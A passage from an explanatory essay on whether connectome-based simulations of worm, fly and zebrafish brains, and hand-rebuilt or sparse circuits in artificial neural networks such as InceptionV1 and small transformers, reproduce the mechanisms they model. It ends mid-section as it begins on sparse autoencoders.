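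Some predictions were about things nobody knew. Biologists had thought that taste neurons labelled Ir94e help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress MN9, but not enough to silence it when the sugar signal was strong. In living flies, activating the Ir94e neurons reduced proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution but did not stop feeding on a strong one. The model also predicted that sugar and water signals share many neurons. Flies with silenced sugar neurons were less likely to extend the proboscis to plain water.

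The antennal grooming circuit gave the clearest case in which simulating the network worked better than reading the wiring directly. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect to a neuron called aBN1. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from aBN1 confirmed this. The synapse counts alone, 103 from JO-CE and 78 from JO-F, would have suggested that both groups activate it. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three let JO-F activate it. Nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

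Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right. Without the 106 cell types above, most of which had no effect, the figure was 84%. The results did not depend much on the tuned value, since accuracy was still 85% with synapses 30% weaker and 88% with synapses 30% stronger. The assumption about glutamate mattered more. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

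Most of the model's mistakes had understandable causes. A neuron called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in flies but not in the model. It seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in the model because that second neuron is already silent. Another neuron, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. Blocking a gene in Usnea that neurons need to make neuropeptides reduced feeding just as silencing Usnea did, so Usnea probably relies on the extrasynaptic signalling that the model leaves out.

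A mechanistic equivalent has to pass tests of altered neurons like those Shiu and colleagues ran. Their model passed many of them for two short pathways from sense organs to movement, mostly on yes-or-no questions. That probably explains why it succeeded with such crude neurons when the worm model failed, since Randi and colleagues tested the worm model on how strongly each neuron would respond. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to predict poorly for circuits that depend on steady background inhibition or on neuromodulators.

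### Recordings from 43 cell types

*Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) tested connectome-based predictions against new recordings from the fly's visual system. Currier and Clandinin measured the visual responses of 43 cell types, including each cell's receptive field (the part of the scene it responds to).

Some predictions from wiring were accurate. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted that three Dm3 types and three TmY types respond to the orientation of lines and edges. Recordings matched the predictions for the Dm3 and TmY9 types, according to Yongqi Li's summary of Currier and Clandinin's paper (2025). Currier (2025), in *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics in the fly*, reports that the connectome also accurately predicted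 preferences for direction and colour.

Predictions from wiring have also succeeded outside vision. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a prediction, based on where their synapses lie, that eight neurons in the nerve cord would influence the fly's escape circuit. When experimenters then activated these neurons, the giant fibre, the circuit's main output neuron, became more excitable.

Other predictions about vision failed. The width of a neuron's branches did not significantly predict the size of its receptive field (Li reports a correlation of 0.19). The number of synapses a neuron receives did not predict how strongly it responds either, although their density did (a correlation of 0.55).

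Adding up the activity of a neuron's inputs in proportion to their synapse counts also described its response poorly. Li reports that only about 10% of connections provide at least 5% of a neuron's input, but that a model in which these strong inputs dominate predicted responses better for 28 of the 43 types. Strong inputs to the same neuron also tended to respond similarly.

Cell types with similar connections did not tend to have similar responses, the finding that most complicates inferring function from wiring. Li's summary describes the two kinds of similarity as uncorrelated. Yet in an earlier version of the study, which covered 91 cell types, physiology predicted wiring better than wiring predicted physiology.

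An invented example shows how this asymmetry could arise. Suppose that of 1,000 pairs of cell types, 400 have similar wiring, 50 have similar responses, and 40 have both. Then 80% of the pairs with similar responses also have similar wiring, but only 10% of the pairs with similar wiring also have similar responses.

These results limit what we can infer from the successful models, but they don't contradict those models. Lappalainen and colleagues mainly tested preferences for light, dark and direction, and direction is among the properties Currier could also predict. Similar wiring can also produce different responses in a simulation, because a small difference in a strong connection may matter more than many shared weak ones. The assumption that failed for receptive fields was about the size of a neuron's branches, whereas the trained models calculate receptive fields from signals passing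 through the network. Their predictions for the main inputs to T4 and T5 agreed with earlier measurements.

The findings are a bigger problem for attempts to guess what an unrecorded neuron does from a recorded neuron with similar connections. They also suggest that the models of Shiu and colleagues, which give every synapse the same strength, would do worse on detailed visual responses than they did on feeding. Clandinin told The Transmitter that connectome-based simulations can provide a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are not useful at a finer resolution. This seems right for wiring alone, but the T4c result suggests that adding a few recordings can make the simulations considerably more precise.

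### Heading, walking and the smallest sufficient circuit

Wiring is more informative when its pattern itself explains what the neurons do. Flies track the direction they are facing with a ring of neurons in the ellipsoid body. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* cites this ring as a case where the pattern of excitation and inhibition explains how a heading signal persists.

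In the usual model, active neurons excite their neighbours on the ring and inhibit those further away, so one patch of activity sustains itself while the rest of the ring stays quiet. When the fly turns, other inputs move the patch around the ring. The ring works like the two-neuron memory switch, but with many possible states instead of two. Shiu and colleagues note that a model with spiking neurons much like theirs had already reproduced this behaviour.

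The heading circuit should also have been a favourable test case for Beiran and Litwin-Kumar. A heading is a single angle, so the activity that represents it has few dimensions and should need few recordings.

Walking is harder to explain from the wiring because so many neurons could contribute. Pugliese and colleagues simulated the whole network using the fly's connectome, removed neurons until the walking rhythm stopped, and were left with 148. Only three were interneurons, which connect other neurons to each other. The rest receive the stimulus or drive the muscles.

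In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this result depends on the choices behind it. They gave the simulated neurons 32 new sets of randomly drawn parameters, and the 148-neuron circuit kept its rhythm every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its rhythm score fell by only 0.017 on average. Removing any one of the three interneurons stopped the circuit from working, and replacing one with its same-type partner from the other side of the body did not repair it.

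Mahdavi and colleagues counted only parameter sets with which the full network already produced the walking rhythm, since otherwise there would be no rhythm for the small circuit to preserve. The 32 successes therefore show that the small circuit produces the rhythm when the full network does, not that the wiring produces it with any parameters.

The smallest circuit also depended on how much loss the researchers would accept and on the task. With a permitted loss of 0.05, they found only the published circuit at that size. At 0.10, they found alternatives with 148 or 149 neurons. In one of these, another interneuron performed most of the function of a missing one. When they changed only the task, the best solutions had 155 and 149 neurons and shared only three of the 11 neurons that the search could keep or remove.

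In a simulation of the fly's whole central nervous system, the same team found that the input and output neurons could not perform the chosen task alone, but that adding 93 others gave an acceptable circuit. The circuit was this small under a loose standard, which permitted a loss of 0.47, nearly half of the scale.

A small sufficient circuit is easier to explain than a whole connectome, and three interneurons are few enough for someone to work out by hand how they generate a rhythm. But Mahdavi and colleagues stress that all their results come from simulations, and that a living fly may need neurons that a simulation can do without. Unlike the full network, the small circuit reportedly didn't change the frequency of its rhythm with the stimulus, even in the simulation, so the three interneurons may explain why the legs move rhythmically but not how the fly changes pace.

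## Does a simulated animal that behaves correctly show that its brain model is right?

The whole-brain fly model of Shiu and colleagues had no body, so it could predict which neurons fire but not simulate behaviour. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, joined that model to a simulated fly body and released a video. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. One of the company's founders wrote in a post, which Human Progress reprinted, that the "emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove these behaviours. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal".

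### What Eon's brain model controlled

Two days later the company explained its methods. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work as mostly an integration of models that other researchers had published:

| Part | Origin | How its values were set |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues | Wiring, plus one tuned synapse strength |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues | Training on a motion task |
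| Body with 87 joints | NeuroMechFly, a published model | X-ray scan of a fly |
| Walking movements | NeuroMechFly's controllers, slightly modified | Training to imitate walking flies |
| Links between brain and body | Eon Systems | Partly from known roles of neurons, partly by hand |

The brain model and simulated body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, and the signal spreads through the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons. oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. Most of these are among the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord.

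The brain model determines when the fly walks and which way it turns, but the trained controllers move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord move the legs, and Eon simulated none of them. The visual activity in the video hardly affects what the fly does, and Eon calls it "decorative".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the announcement, argues that a short script could replace the connectome by making the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body that can already walk can hide a bad brain model, because it turns even a badly timed signal into a normal step.

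These criticisms of the video are right, but they could lead readers to underrate the brain model. The routes from sugar to MN9 and from the antennae to the grooming neurons come from the wiring, and Shiu and colleagues had tested parts of both in living flies. But that evidence existed before the model had a body, and the video adds very little to it. Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without defining it. The figure probably comes from the earlier tests of the model without a body and does not describe the simulated fly's behaviour.

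Eon's account is much more cautious than its headline. The company says the work does not prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and lists learning, hunger and hormones among the things the model lacks. Philip Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

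### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the announcement, Brunton and colleagues posted a deliberately absurd counterexample, the digital sphinx. It has the connectome of *C. elegans* and the body of a fly, and signals pass through it in three steps:

1. The fly's body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast these are changing. A random projection feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, meaning that each neuron gets a randomly weighted sum of the readings. A neuron that detects chemicals in a worm may now receive the angle of a knee.
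2. The simulated worm network passes the signals on. Its connection strengths come from synapse counts and its signs from neurotransmitters.
3. An artificial network called the motor decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators, which move the joints of the six legs.

The team trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The goal was to match the recorded joint movements of real walking flies. Training did not change the random projection or the worm network.

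The sphinx walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues nevertheless call the model "scientifically meaningless". Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body.

A simplified example shows why the worm's wiring mattered so little. Suppose a leg joint should follow the rhythm sin(t + 30°), and the decoder can only add up the activity of two neurons with adjustable weights. In one network, the neurons follow sin(t) and cos(t), so the decoder learns the weights 0.87 and 0.5, and the joint moves correctly. In another, they follow sin(t) and sin(t + 60°), so the decoder learns 0.58 and 0.58, and the joint moves the same way. Almost any two neurons with this rhythm would work if they were out of step with each other, so we can't tell from the movement which network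 produced it.

The real decoder is more flexible than this, and its input was already rhythmic because the stepping legs drove the worm neurons in cycles through the body's sensors. Engineers use the same method in reservoir computing, where they leave a complicated network fixed and train only the part that reads it. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could therefore have worked equally well. They also think that training the worm's synapses would have made the problem worse by giving the model even more freedom to fit the walking data.

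Eon's fly differs from the sphinx in that Eon read neurons with known roles, such as DNa02, which is involved in turning, and did not connect sensors at random. But in both models, a trained component outside the connectome produces the steps. The sphinx shows that realistic walking is not evidence for a brain model, but it does not test whether Eon's model chooses the right behaviour at the right time.

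### What the reviewers wanted

The journal eLife published Brunton and colleagues' paper in August 2026 with three reviews. The editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis, a better description of the methods and a discussion of the deeper difficulties of modelling brains.

The first reviewer wanted the team to replace the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system, an experiment the team had argued for but not run. The reviewer also pointed out that imitating a stretch of walking may be an easy computation, in which case success is little evidence that a model is right, even if it is made entirely from biological data. The reviewer added that the same warning applies to any model with many fitted parameters, however it was trained.

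The other two reviewers were less sure that the sphinx is meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the connectome might have contributed a real rhythm that the decoder adapted to legs. One reviewer suspected that a worm's brain would do worse at something like visual navigation, and also asked how anyone could have told from the model's results whether it was meaningful, even if it had contained a fly's brain and sensible connections.

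### Fly wiring against random wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already compared real and random wiring, using a fly's connectome, in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They kept the connections fixed but trained other parts of the model, including a decoder and a set of numbers for every neuron. The model first learned to imitate an existing walking program, then improved through reinforcement learning.

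They put three other networks through the same training. One was a rewired connectome, in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but not its partners. Another had the same number of neurons and connections, placed at random. The third was an ordinary layered network. The table gives each network's average error, in degrees, in the direction the simulated fly faced:

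| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning about 230° per second | Turning about 400° per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The random network steered fairly well in a straight line but failed completely on the sharpest turn. This suggests that "equally well" is too strong, at least for harder movements, although the result doesn't apply directly to the sphinx, which had a different design. The rewired network handled the sharp turn, so the random one probably failed in large part because its neurons had the wrong number of connections.

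The fly's wiring performed best of the four networks, but that does not mean the model's neurons behave like a fly's. Jin and colleagues assume that glutamate excites neurons, whereas Shiu and colleagues assume that it inhibits them, so at least one of the two models has the wrong sign for many connections. Feeding depended on that assumption in Shiu and colleagues' model, but walking seems far less sensitive to it. Even a version of the connectome with no signs or synapse counts did better than the other three networks, so we can't tell from good walking whether the signs are right.

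### When a simulated body helps

Brunton and colleagues think simulated animals can be powerful models even with imperfect parts, if researchers connect the brain model accurately to real muscles and sensors and use it to make testable predictions.

A model from the same laboratory produced rhythmic activity without a trained decoder. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, simulated the nerve cord and looked for neurons that set off a rhythm. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that the motor neurons began to oscillate without any training, and did so in a large majority of simulations with different plausible neuron properties. Most descending neurons produced no rhythm, so the model does not oscillate in response to just any input. The strongest rhythm came from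 DNg100, which was already known to drive forward walking.

Predictions from connectome models have also held up in living flies. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a study of how flies stop walking. It found that one group of neurons inhibits the brain's walking commands and another, in the nerve cord, actively stops the legs. The models predicted how these neurons suppress walking and in which sensory situations each group acts, and experiments confirmed the predictions.

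A simulated body is sometimes most useful when it behaves wrongly. *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated zebrafish that, like the real fish, uses vision to hold its position. When shown an artificial shearing pattern, it behaved differently from real fish. According to Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision equipped robotic fish*, the team then returned to the microscope to record tens of thousands of neurons and found subtypes that the simulation had predicted but researchers had overlooked. Adding these made the simulated fish behave much more like a real one. A flexible decoder might have learned to correct the mismatch, leaving the team no reason to look for the missing neurons.

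### Controls that can expose a wrong brain model

Four controls would usually be enough to answer the reviewer's question. Each can show that a model reproduces an animal's behaviour without reproducing the mechanism that produces it.

| Control | What researchers do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random or scrambled wiring | Replace the connectome and repeat all the training | The behaviour is just as good |
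| Wrong species | Do the same with another animal's connectome | The behaviour is just as good |
| Silencing named neurons | Switch off the same neuron in the model and in the animal | The two change in different ways |
| Behaviour not used in training | Give both a new task or stimulus | The model does not respond as the animal does |

Controls that swap the wiring show only whether the behaviour depends on it. A fitted worm model passed the scrambled-wiring test on neural responses, and Jin and colleagues' fly model passed it on walking, but the fly model could still use the fly's wiring in a way no real fly does.

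Silencing neurons is a better test of mechanism, provided researchers don't retrain the decoder afterwards, since retraining could compensate for the missing neuron. They should also choose neurons that have no hand-made link to the body. Silencing DNa02 in Eon's fly would weaken its steering, but only because Eon connected DNa02 to steering. The three inhibitory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' grooming circuit would be a better choice because Eon added no such link for them.

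Testing a model on new tasks can reveal that it has only memorised a performance. After the release of the male fly's connectome, programmers posted videos of simulated flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that one of these flies was overtrained on a single music track, made little use of what it saw and could not play other tracks. Mineault concluded that where people had trained a very flexible program on top of the wiring, "the connectome is beside the point". Accuracy on familiar data can also mislead when a model predicts neural activity instead of movements. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was fully known, and found that such accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model had recovered the true mechanism.

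Eon's account of its fly reports none of these controls, and the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that it was unclear whether the model was any more accurate than a random network. It probably is more accurate for feeding, because shuffling the connection strengths in the original brain model almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9. A shuffled version of Eon's fly would therefore usually fail to eat the banana, even if it reached it. But its steps would look as good as before whenever oDN1 was active, because the walking controllers would be unchanged.

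## Can people rebuild part of an artificial network by hand from its features?

None of the worm and fly models was rebuilt from an explanation of how the circuit works. Artificial networks are better suited to this kind of rebuilding because researchers can read every weight. In the clearest success, from 2021, researchers rebuilt by hand ten neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1.

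### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

Each of the ten neurons responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple check that the ten belong together. As an image that excites one neuron is slowly rotated, that neuron stops responding and the one that prefers the next orientation starts.

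The network builds these detectors in stages. Neurons in the first layer are edge filters, which respond to a change from light to dark at a particular angle. Later neurons combine the edge filters into detectors for rough lines, and then combine those into detectors for clean lines and small curves. The ten full curve detectors get most of their input from the line and small-curve detectors.

The weights in the last stage are easy to interpret. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons at every position in an image, so the connection from one kind of neuron to another is a grid of weights, here five by five, with one weight for each relative position. Between an early curve detector and a full detector with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. So the full detector becomes active when early detectors respond to short pieces of curve in the right places, running in the right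 direction. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. This probably explains why the full detectors don't respond to a curve turned by 180 degrees, although the early ones still respond weakly.

Rotational symmetry makes the account much shorter. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the grid of weights rotates with the detector. Connecting ten early detectors to ten full ones, all evenly spaced by angle, would take 100 grids, or 2,500 weights. But if only the angle between two detectors matters, ten grids are enough, because the other 90 are rotated versions of them. Across the whole curve circuit, symmetries like this reduce what needs explaining about 50-fold.

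### Setting 50,000 weights by hand

Chris Olah tested the explanation by building a curve detector from it. Olah and colleagues call the result a "cleanroom reimplementation", a software term for a program written from a description of another program, without looking at its code. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Olah set these roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the original network's weights.

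Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the hand-made neurons with the learned ones on artificial images of curves. The hand-made neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations. But they were less robust to colour and texture, which the learned detectors largely ignore when responding to a curve. The learned network's shape neurons take in more and more information about texture from layer to layer, and its curve detectors have many small weights that the researchers could not explain. The texture information and the small weights may account for some of the robustness that the hand-made neurons lack.

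This circuit was rebuilt from an explanation, which is a stronger result than anything from the worm or fly. Olah had learned how the circuit works by studying its original weights, but the new weights were based on his explanation, not copied from the originals. However, matching responses to drawn curves doesn't show that the later layers of InceptionV1 could use the hand-made neurons in place of the original ones.

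The work was also slow, and the team spent months on the curve family after expecting to spend a week. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and added that no one understood any non-trivial network completely. Even the curve family was incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors that no single neuron represents and that filled gaps left by the original neurons.

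### Addition on a circle

In a second case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a whole network, though a tiny one, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It was a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and its other layers process each position separately.

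This transformer learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 50 + 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by rotation. Imagine the numbers placed around a clock face with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and passing the top of the clock takes care of the remainder. The network uses five such clocks at once, with different frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a clock with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 113 takes the hand around k times. The computation has three steps:

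1. The network converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles on each clock.
2. The attention layer and the neurons after it combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle. They use the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching one for sines.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) on each clock and add up the results. The network chooses the c with the highest total.

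If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. A wrong answer can do almost as well on one clock, but not on all five. The table shows some candidate answers to 50 + 80, assuming that all the clocks count equally:

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
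| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

On the first clock alone, 25 scores 0.998 and is nearly impossible to tell from 17. With all five clocks, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which get only about half the correct answer's total.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activity with these formulas raised the network's loss (the error that training reduces) by only 3% and did not change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the output was mostly noise.

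These tests matter because a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder would give the same answers as the network, but it would have no frequencies to remove and so would be equivalent only in behaviour.

The account also explained why the network improved suddenly during training. The network first memorised its examples and failed on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs jumped, an effect called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the clocks had formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The jump came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

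### The same task, a different mechanism

Networks much like this one often learn a different way to add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a "Pizza" algorithm that starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, whereas the "Clock" algorithm adds their angles. When the researchers varied the networks' width and attention strength, the algorithm the networks learned changed sharply from one to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

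This is another example of degeneracy, like the lobster's stomach rhythm, but here researchers can look inside each network and see which mechanism it uses. It also means that Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how their networks add may not hold for a new network, so researchers still have to check.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each clock gives several candidate answers nearly equal scores, and only the right answer scores well on every clock. The abstract description and the more specific one can both be correct. The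 abstract one explains why either kind of network gets the sum right, but a researcher would still need to know whether the network uses Clock or Pizza in order to predict the effect of altering one neuron.

Multiplication seemed much harder to explain. Networks that learned to multiply and take the remainder appeared to use every frequency at once, so researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had been using the wrong frequencies. When the divisor is prime, every nonzero remainder is the remainder of a power of one well-chosen number, so multiplying remainders means adding exponents. With a divisor of 7, for example, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so their product, 12, has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent showed that the network used a few clean frequencies and added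 on a circle. Failing to find a simple mechanism is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Replacing part of a network with formulas tests an explanation only on the inputs that researchers try. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, in which researchers use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value.

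The networks were small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so if the input is 30, 30, 30 and 31, the 31 gets slightly more than half of the attention.

Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running all 16.8 million possible inputs, without understanding how it works. An explanation allows a shorter proof because it shows which inputs can be skipped. For example, the order of the numbers hardly affects these networks' output. Gross and colleagues also showed that if a network is right on certain simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the more varied inputs made from them. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation does not cover does the most damage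 possible.

The table gives average results for 151 networks:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Using a little understanding of the network therefore made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof lowered the guarantee far more, because it relied on the explanation where the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof's length and its guarantee have to be judged together, because brute force gives the best guarantee without any understanding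 of the network.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival explanations of networks that learn operations similar to modular addition by using each explanation to construct proofs about the networks. The newer explanation gave shorter proofs with better guarantees. Comparing proofs is more objective than asking which explanation sounds more convincing.

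But a good explanation can still give a poor guarantee. Every part of a network deviates slightly from any simple account of it. These small errors do little harm in practice, but a proof must allow for them all adding up in the worst way unless someone can show why they don't. In one of Gross and colleagues' attempts, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the method would penalise good explanations of deep networks. People also wrote the earlier proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

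### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also change the network instead of how they read it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, the network cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

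To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its ability to do the task, freezing each removed part at its average activity. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance on the task.

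One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry signals between layers) and nine connections, few enough to describe in full:

1. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
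2. In a later layer, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The same component copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the network predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

A second circuit predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, because one list can sit inside another. The network averages a bracket signal over all the text so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold, rather than counting the open brackets. For example, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, and the network should wrongly predict a single bracket.

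Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete network made it. They could also make the network close a simple list twice by putting extra open brackets in a comment before it. The long lists also caused errors in dense transformers of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method. These predictions are probably the best evidence in the study, because an explanation is much more convincing when it predicts unexpected failures than when it only accounts for successes.

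The sparse models have readable wiring, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a given total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

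They also chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks the type of a variable, was only partly readable. Later work on individual weights is more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

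Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to extend the benefits to dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

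### From a network to a program

If an explanation is complete, someone should be able to write it as a program. The bracket circuit is nearly short enough to write from memory:

```
average = open_brackets_so_far / tokens_so_far
answer = "]]" if average > threshold else "]"
```

This program models the network accurately because it makes the same mistakes on long Python lists. If a programmer corrected it by counting unclosed brackets, it would handle Python better but explain the network less well, since it would no longer make those mistakes. People who turn networks into code therefore need to test the code on inputs where the network fails, as well as on those where it succeeds.

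Olah built the curve detector by going from a program to a network's weights. Other researchers have tried to automate the opposite step, from network to program. Gross and colleagues cite work by Michaud and colleagues, who automatically produced programs from recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one step at a time, and the ones in that work had an internal state of only two numbers. Another approach is to train networks under the limits of a programming language. Gao and colleagues mention that Friedman and colleagues trained transformers whose circuits resemble programs in RASP, a language for describing what transformers can compute.

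These programs all describe small networks or simple tasks. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions, so people would probably need automated help to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. A faithful program for those things might be no easier to understand than the weights.

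## Can learned features replace the network they were taken from?

Researchers have successfully built curve detectors by hand, but nobody can set the weights of a whole language model that way. Instead, they train a second network to rewrite or replace part of the model, using units they hope are easier to understand. These replacements can now cover many layers at once, but they perform considerably worse than the original, and someone can build one without understanding what any of its parts do.

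### Rewriting activity as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder takes the activity at one point in a network, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

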